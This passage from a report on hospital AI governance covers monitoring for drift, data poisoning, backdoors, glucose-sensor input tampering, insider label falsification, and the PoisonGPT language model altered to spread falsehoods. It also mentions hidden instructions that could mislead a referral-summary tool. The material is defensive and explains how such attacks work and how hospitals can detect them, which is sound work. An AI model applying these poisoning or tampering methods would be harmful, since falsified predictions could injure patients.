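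The team also needs a fixed test set, like the golden set in AEGIS, that nobody who supplies training data can change. It can reveal widespread damage, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from every test case. The team also has to add newer patients from time to time and give each addition the same protection.

Running the old and new models on the same patients can narrow the search. Suppose the models disagree on 2% of 10,000 patients overall, but on 15% of the 300 patients from one clinic. The clinic then has 45 disagreements instead of the expected 6, and someone should read those cases. The new model may well be right, because it was retrained to correct the old one.

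Abtahi and colleagues propose adding models from other vendors to this comparison. If all the current models disagree with the old version, medical practice has probably changed. If one current model disagrees with all the others, its training data may need checking. They call the method MEDLEY and describe it as unvalidated. They have not measured how many false alarms it would cause or how much it would cost to run several models on every patient.

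Finally, the team should compare errors by age, sex, ethnicity, clinic and device, as it would for any update, because a targeted attack might affect only one group. This check is again less reliable for small groups. An attack on a group that already receives worse care may look like an existing inequality, so the team should check where the data came from before accepting that explanation.

### How a false glucose reading reaches the prediction

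An attacker who can change the data a finished model receives does not need to poison its training data. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) examines this kind of attack in a system for people with diabetes. A sensor on the body measures glucose and sends the readings over Bluetooth to a phone app, which passes them to a model on a remote server. The model predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and the system uses the prediction to suggest an insulin dose or control a pump.

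The commercial product's algorithm is secret, so the researchers used a published model as a stand-in. They tested it on eight weeks of data from six patients with type 1 diabetes. The simulated attacker could see other data on the phone, such as meals and insulin doses, but could change only the sensor readings. The false readings had to stay within a range that occurs in real patients.

The researchers measured how often the model predicted high glucose when the true level was normal or low. For normal levels, the rate ranged across patients from 67.4% to 100% when fasting and from 44.2% to 97.9% after meals. For dangerously low levels, at which extra insulin could kill a patient, it ranged from 72.4% to 100% when fasting and from 28.0% to 100% after meals.

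These figures measure wrong predictions, not insulin overdoses, because the researchers didn't calculate doses. For fasting patients, a prediction just above 125 mg/dL counted as high, although it might hardly change the dose. The researchers altered stored readings and relied on earlier research to argue that an attacker could do the same over Bluetooth. They knew of no real attack on such a system.

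The false readings were in the high range, so a model that predicted high glucose was largely correct given its input. A more robust model would therefore give limited protection. The system has to verify that the readings come from the sensor and that nobody has changed them on the way.

The researchers also examined 20 of the 521 AI-enabled devices that US regulators had authorized by late 2022. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease used a camera that came with a Windows 7 computer that had known security flaws. The manufacturer had assessed its own software but not the camera. According to the paper, more than 80% of manufacturers gave no information about their security assessment or used an inadequate method. This figure comes from public documents, so some manufacturers may have done more than they published.

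A compromised device can also poison later versions of a model. Elnawawy and colleagues warn that because hospitals use the same equipment for many patients, an attacker who controlled a device for long enough could corrupt much of the data used in the next retraining.

### Controls between the device and the model

Each step between a device and a model needs its own control, because protecting one step doesn't repair data that someone has already changed:

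| Step | Control | Main cost | What it can't stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner or sensor | Device authentication, in which the device proves its identity with a secret key | Managing the keys and replacing devices that can't store one | False data from a genuine device with compromised software |
| Network or Bluetooth link | Encrypted transfer that detects changes | Updating or replacing old equipment | Changes before sending or after arrival |
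| Image file | Digital signature | Signing again after compression or cropping | A false image that the scanner itself signs |
| Archive and health record | Write permissions | Slower work and exceptions for emergencies | Misuse by someone with permission |
| Every system on the route | Logs | Storage, and staff time to read them | The change itself, which a log only records |
| Model | Verified model files | Obtaining proof of origin and checking every update | Poisoning before the developer approved the file |

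A digital signature protects a file from undetected tampering better than a plain hash, which investigators can use to compare two copies. Someone who alters an image can calculate a new hash and replace the old one, but can't produce a valid signature without the scanner's secret key. Ordinary processing can invalidate a signature, just as it can change a hash. If this happens to 1% of 10,000 scans a month, staff will have 100 false alarms to investigate.

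The hospital should send copies of its logs to a system that the people whose actions are logged can't edit. Otherwise, an administrator could change an image and delete the log entry, leaving little evidence.

Model files need checking because a tampered model can look normal. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, an open language model altered to give false information about chosen subjects. Its creators put it on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, to show how easily users might download it. Comparing the file with the original developer's signed version would reveal such a change.

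Abtahi and colleagues point out that building a model in-house doesn't remove this risk, because hospitals usually start from someone else's pre-trained model. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* recommends that hospital security staff verify where the training data and the model came from, then test the model for backdoors. It advises escalating a failed model for investigation instead of simply rejecting it, since the failure may indicate a sophisticated attack.

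### What the ACR and SIIM guidelines ask for

In August 2025, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) published cybersecurity guidelines for imaging departments in a white paper, *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines recommend combining administrative, technical and physical safeguards. XIFIN's *ACR and SIIM Issue Roadmap to Strengthen Radiology Cybersecurity* (2025) lists the main recommendations as access controls, encryption, vendor oversight, staff training and regular drills for working without computer systems.

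Access controls and encryption protect several steps in the table. Drills make it safer to switch off a suspect model or archive because staff already know how to work without it, but they don't prevent tampering. Both drills and training take staff time.

Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports from the authors' talk that data can be at risk at every transfer, from the order for a scan to the radiologist's report. Reza Forghani, one of the authors, warned that hospitals should never load USB drives or image discs into their systems without a rigorous check. Such checks matter for AI models too, because a disc from an outside clinic can carry altered images as well as harmful software.

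The guidelines are mainly a response to ransomware and stolen data. Healthcare in Europe cites FBI figures of 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at US healthcare organizations in 2025. These figures don't show how common poisoning is, because ransomware usually makes data unavailable, which staff notice immediately, whereas poisoning changes data that they continue to use. Po-Hao Chen, the white paper's first author, said there are no published data on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically.

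The ACR also approved a practice parameter for imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting, according to The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter* (2026). This document is separate from the cybersecurity guidelines.

### The authorized insider

An employee who misuses normal access can get past every control in the table, because the device is genuine, the transfer is secure, the signature is valid, and the log records what looks like routine work by an authorized person. The typical attacker in the scenarios by Abtahi and colleagues is an insider of this kind, such as a radiology technician or research coordinator who can add training data but has no access to the model's code.

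The hospital can limit how much of a training set comes from one person and require a second person to approve changes to labels. It can also check a random sample of each contributor's work. Suppose an employee has labelled 5,000 of a million training images, and 250 of those labels (5%) are false. A random check of 100 images from the whole set has a 2.5% chance of including at least one of the false labels. A random check of 100 images from that employee's work has a 99.4% chance.

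With 200 contributors, checking 100 images from each means 20,000 reviews, or about 333 hours at one minute per image. A hospital could reduce the work by concentrating on diagnoses where a missed case would do the most harm. Reviewers should not see the original label. They can find a false label only if the image clearly contradicts it, so an insider who changes the labels only on borderline cases could pass the check.

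## Assigning responsibility and reporting failures

A control chart or a random check of training labels protects patients only if someone is assigned to do it and has enough time. The work is split between organizations, because many hospitals use models they didn't build. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that among US hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 80% had models from the company that supplied their health-record software, 52% had models from other companies, and 50% had developed some themselves.

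### Who does what

| Who | Main duties | What they can't easily see or judge alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | Tests and repairs the model, warns hospitals of faults, reports injuries to the regulator | What happened to each hospital's patients |
| Hospital's AI committee | Approves models, sets risk levels and minimum accuracy | Problems on a ward between meetings |
| Clinical owner | Judges what an error means for patients, collects complaints from staff | A slow decline across thousands of patients |
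| Data team | Runs the monitoring, investigates alarms | Whether a loss of accuracy is medically acceptable |
| IT and security staff | Maintain data feeds, control write access, investigate tampering | Whether a prediction is medically wrong |
| Regulator | Authorizes devices, collects injury reports, oversees recalls | How a model performs at one hospital |

A hospital that builds its own model also takes on the manufacturer's work of testing and repairing it.

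The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US nonprofit, brought together health-care leaders to compare how they monitor AI. IHI's *AI Monitoring* reports that some organizations make three people jointly responsible for each model: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. It also describes a model for heart-failure readmissions that passed the data team's test because its AUROC was high enough. The oversight committee then asked how often the model's flags were right and learned that most were wrong.

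Shared responsibility can also leave gaps. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and about a quarter named four. Each group may assume that another is monitoring the model. A hospital can avoid this by naming one person who must respond to a model's alarms, and a deputy for when that person is away.

### Setting monitoring by risk

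Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025), in a science advisory on heart and stroke care, call for evaluation and monitoring in proportion to risk. A hospital might start with levels like these:

| Risk | Example | Check inputs | Check accuracy | Respond to an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Sepsis alert | Daily | Monthly | The same day |
| Medium | Priority list for nursing visits | Monthly | Every three months | Within a week |
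| Low | Prediction of missed appointments | Every three months | Yearly | Within a month |

Suppose a hospital has 100 AI tools, and fully monitoring each one takes 20 hours a month. Fully monitoring all of them would take 2,000 hours a month, the work of about 12 full-time staff. If 15 tools get full monitoring, 35 get four hours each and 50 get one hour each, the total falls to 490 hours a month, or about three full-time staff.

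Vulnerability to attack needs a separate rating from drift, because a tool that summarizes referral letters may be little affected by drift but still be easy to mislead with a hidden instruction. The rating should depend on who can write to the tool's inputs and what the tool can do.

IHI recommends that every model have, at minimum, a fixed monitoring schedule, a list of measures to report and thresholds that trigger a formal review. It says that best practices for monitoring generative AI, including language models, are still developing. Teams that use these tools should therefore specify how they will check them, rather than just promise to.

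### Who may switch a model off

ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, advises hospitals to settle this question before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports on a talk by ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, and distinguishes between overriding a tool immediately, suspending it across a unit and bringing it back into use.

A clinician should be able to override the model for one patient without asking anyone. The senior nurse or doctor on duty should be able to suspend it for a ward at any hour, because waiting for a committee could expose more patients to its errors. Security staff also need to be able to suspend a data route at any hour if they suspect tampering.

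Turning the model back on is usually less urgent than turning it off, so the committee can first ask the data team for test results. The clinical owner shouldn't make this decision alone, since that person may have argued for buying the model.

A drill can show whether the plan for turning off the model works. It may show that the person on duty at 3 a.m. cannot access the right setting, or that alerts keep appearing on some screens after the model is off. Staff also need to practise the checks they would do without the model.

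Schabacker also questioned how much protection a nominal human check provides. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray without knowing how often a quick look catches serious errors. The hospital has to define what the reviewer should check and to measure how well the review works.

### What a contract must secure

A hospital can't monitor a commercial model properly if the vendor keeps the predictions or changes the model without notice. The contract should therefore cover:

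| What the hospital needs | Why |
| --- | --- |
| Every prediction, with its inputs, time and model version | To compare predictions with outcomes and investigate errors |
| Storage until outcomes are known | If the vendor deletes data after 30 days, nobody can check a 90-day prediction |
| Notice of updates and time to test them | So that the data team can compare the versions and tell staff what has changed |
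| A description of the training data | To see which patients and equipment it covers |
| Permission to test a copy with altered inputs | To measure how easily an attack could mislead the model |
| The right to suspend the model without a penalty | So that cost doesn't delay a safety decision |
| Warnings about faults found at other hospitals | To act before the same fault affects its own patients |

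A standard log format such as MedLog could make the first item easier to specify. Schabacker wants suppliers to provide a disclosure that he compares to a nutrition label, and a purchasing committee could ask for one before it signs a contract.

A contract that requires notice before updates needs an exception for urgent security repairs. If attackers are already using a flaw, waiting two weeks for a local test could be more dangerous than installing the repair at once. The contract can allow immediate installation and require the test soon afterwards.

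### How Mount Sinai and Inova organize the work

Mount Sinai Health System in New York has more than 100 AI uses in operation, about a third of them developed in-house. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* describes Mount Sinai's independent assurance lab, a team that tests higher-risk tools for accuracy, bias and possible harm before launch and monitors them afterwards. The lab makes recommendations to a separate governance team, so the people who test a tool don't make the final decision about it.

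Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month, a rate that would double the total in about six months. Inova used to collect information in Word documents and spreadsheets and relied partly on vendors' reports, which covered one feature at a time and were hard to compare.

Both organizations now use a monitoring platform from the company Signal 1. Jon McManus, Inova's chief data and AI officer, says that standard sets of measures cover about 95% of what is typically needed to monitor an application, and that staff add the rest. This isn't an independent assessment, because Inova helped develop the platform. The 95% refers to the choice of measures, not the share of errors they detect.

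Mount Sinai was about six weeks into its project when it spoke to TechTarget. It planned to test the platform on four very different technologies and compare the results with its existing process before deciding how widely to use it. Neither organization has reported that the platform detected drift earlier or prevented harm. IHI says that off-the-shelf tools for continuously tracking performance, including in subgroups of patients, don't yet exist.

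### How many US hospitals monitor their models

The latest national figures on monitoring come from the 2024 survey. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some models after launch, but only 58% said they did so for all or most of them. Another 18% didn't know, although the survey asked that the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT answer it.

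The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% in a year, and the share that tested them for bias rose from 44% to 57%.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed the same survey with a somewhat larger group of model users. Of these users, 53.3% monitored most or all of their models, while 32.6% did not test most of their models for accuracy or bias or monitor them after launch.

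These figures may overstate how well hospitals monitor their models. About half of the hospitals answered the survey. The researchers adjusted for differences in size and type, but hospitals with good monitoring may still have been more willing to respond. The published results also don't distinguish a weekly control chart from a yearly look at a vendor's report.

More recent interviews suggest that practice still varies widely. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports on interviews with 27 US health-care leaders in May and June 2026. Of these leaders, 44% had a dedicated environment for testing AI. Some used "validation" to mean checking that a tool fits the workflow, while others meant measuring accuracy, bias and drift over time.

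AI use has meanwhile grown quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and describes this as more than double the 2024 rate. However, the 2024 question covered only tools built into the health record. The share of hospitals using those tools nearly doubled, from 31.5% to 61%. The 2025 results don't include monitoring, so it is unknown whether monitoring kept pace.

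### Hospitals with fewer resources

In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of those in a larger system. Small, rural and independent hospitals that did use it were also less likely to test it on their own patients. These hospitals often have fewer specialists and fewer outcomes to test with.

Some critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, may be adopting generative AI before they have learned to monitor simpler predictive models. Richwine and colleagues found that these hospitals were 8.2 percentage points less likely to use predictive AI than other hospitals with similar characteristics, but they found no clear difference for generative AI.

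Weak evaluation extends beyond small hospitals. Based on figures from Everson and colleagues, about 23% of hospitals using both predictive and generative AI in 2024 did none of the three kinds of evaluation for most of their predictive models. IHI says that most health systems lack the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring. Small hospitals could share a data team or negotiate contracts together, but each would still need someone on site who can switch a model off.

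### US rules

Several US agencies share oversight of medical AI, and no single body coordinates them, as *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* points out. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. US law exempts some decision-support software from the device rules, depending partly on whether clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

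A manufacturer that expects to update a device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they could create. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above 90%. A hospital could therefore receive a retrained model that the FDA has not separately reviewed, which makes notice of updates especially important.

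In a 2025 draft guidance document quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, the FDA also says manufacturers should have a plan for monitoring a device's performance after it goes on the market. Draft guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers already have a legal duty to report serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites Muralidharan and colleagues' 2024 review of reporting gaps, which found a surveillance plan for 9% of FDA-registered AI tools. Manufacturers may have had plans that their public documents didn't mention, so the other 91% of tools didn't necessarily go unmonitored. But the figure does mean that hospitals often can't learn about monitoring from public documents and have to ask the vendor.

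Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet to plan how they will find and repair security flaws. They must also list the device's software components, so that a hospital can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the device. These requirements cover applications submitted since March 2023, but many hospitals still use older equipment. The section doesn't specifically mention adversarial examples, and repairing ordinary security flaws wouldn't stop a faint pattern in an image from misleading a classifier.

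### EU and UK rules

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life, with measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on performance after launch.

Article 26 of the Act also requires hospitals that use high-risk systems to monitor how the systems work, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and assign competent people to oversee the systems. If a system may present a risk, the hospital must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

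A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The original Act included medical devices in the latter category. EU medical-device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products and report serious incidents.

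The UK has no general AI law comparable to the EU's. AI that counts as a medical device must meet the ordinary device rules. According to Rotalinti and colleagues, the developer must provide evidence that the device performs as intended throughout its life. Stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in Great Britain in June 2025.

The UK regulator's expert group suggests judging drift by its speed, size, cause and effect. It also warns that changing a model's alert threshold can greatly affect safety. A hospital that wants to raise a threshold should check with the manufacturer whether the device's authorization covers the new setting. The group's paper is advisory and creates no legal duties.

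### ECRI's work with the FDA

On November 18, 2026, Schabacker said that ECRI had received an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in clinical use. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build this system, which would measure how devices perform over time. He gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals, and the details come from his talk rather than from a published FDA plan.

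Comparing a model's accuracy across many hospitals could help separate a fault in the model from a change at one site. If accuracy falls everywhere after an update, the update is the likely cause. If it falls at only one hospital, staff there can check for a new scanner or a broken data feed.

ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI and has begun to receive reports. Health Data Management doesn't specify how many or whether any involved drift, an attack or an injured patient.

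### What adverse-event databases can show

The FDA collects reports of injuries and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined MAUDE reports on AI devices authorized from 2010 through 2023. Much of the information was missing, and the rest was often inaccurate, vague or misleading. The reports did not cover the size of a model's training data or how well that data represented patients. Without this information, an investigator can't tell whether an injured patient differed from those the model learned from.

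*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared between September 1995 and July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates were lower than those for other devices cleared by the same route. An injury caused by a wrong prediction may be harder to recognize than one caused by a broken part, so the lower rates don't show that AI devices are safer.

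Many reports about AI devices may have nothing to do with the AI. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the FDA's list includes implants and hardware-based systems as well as software. A report about a broken implant says nothing about drift, even if the implant contains a model. To separate the causes, an investigator needs different evidence for each:

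| Cause | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Broken part or programming error | A technical fault that engineers can find or reproduce |
| Model unsuited to the hospital | Poor accuracy from the start |
| Drift | Good accuracy at first, then a decline linked to a change in patients, equipment or care |
| Attack | Altered data or a planted instruction, and signs that someone did it on purpose |

To trace an injury to any of these, the investigator must also show that the fault affected the patient's care and that the patient would probably have been better off without it.

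### Has anyone been injured?

The main studies of drift and attacks don't establish this whole chain for any patient. Kolla and colleagues did not identify any veteran harmed by the decline in the VA risk score's performance, and Epic's poor results at Michigan before the pandemic weren't evidence of drift. The attacks were experiments, except for the one on Doctronic's public chatbot, which was a security test.

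Drift or attacks may have injured patients without anyone identifying them as the cause. A doctor who misses sepsis because no alert appeared may never learn that the model should have raised one. Drift is often visible only across many patients, while an incident report describes a single case. A successful attack on one scan can look like an ordinary misreading.

Suppose drift contributes to 20 serious injuries in a year, and staff recognize the model's role in 5% of them and report 10% of those. The expected number of reports is then 20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.1, and there is about a 90% chance of no reports. These figures are invented and aren't evidence that such harm is common, but they show how patients can be harmed without any reports reaching a database.

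*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the plan for a systematic review, predicted that reports of indirect harm would be especially rare. Hospital-built models and software exempt from the device rules may not appear in device databases at all.

Hospitals can look for errors instead of waiting for someone to report them. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that AI has classified as normal. If 0.5% of these classifications are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 39% chance of containing at least one error, and a sample of 600 has a 95% chance. Staff can then contact the patients whose X-rays were misclassified, some of whom may still benefit from treatment.

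When a hospital reports an injury, it should include the log record of the model's prediction and any recent change in equipment, software or patients. Security staff should add any unexplained edits or logins. Investigators elsewhere could then check whether the same fault has affected other hospitals.
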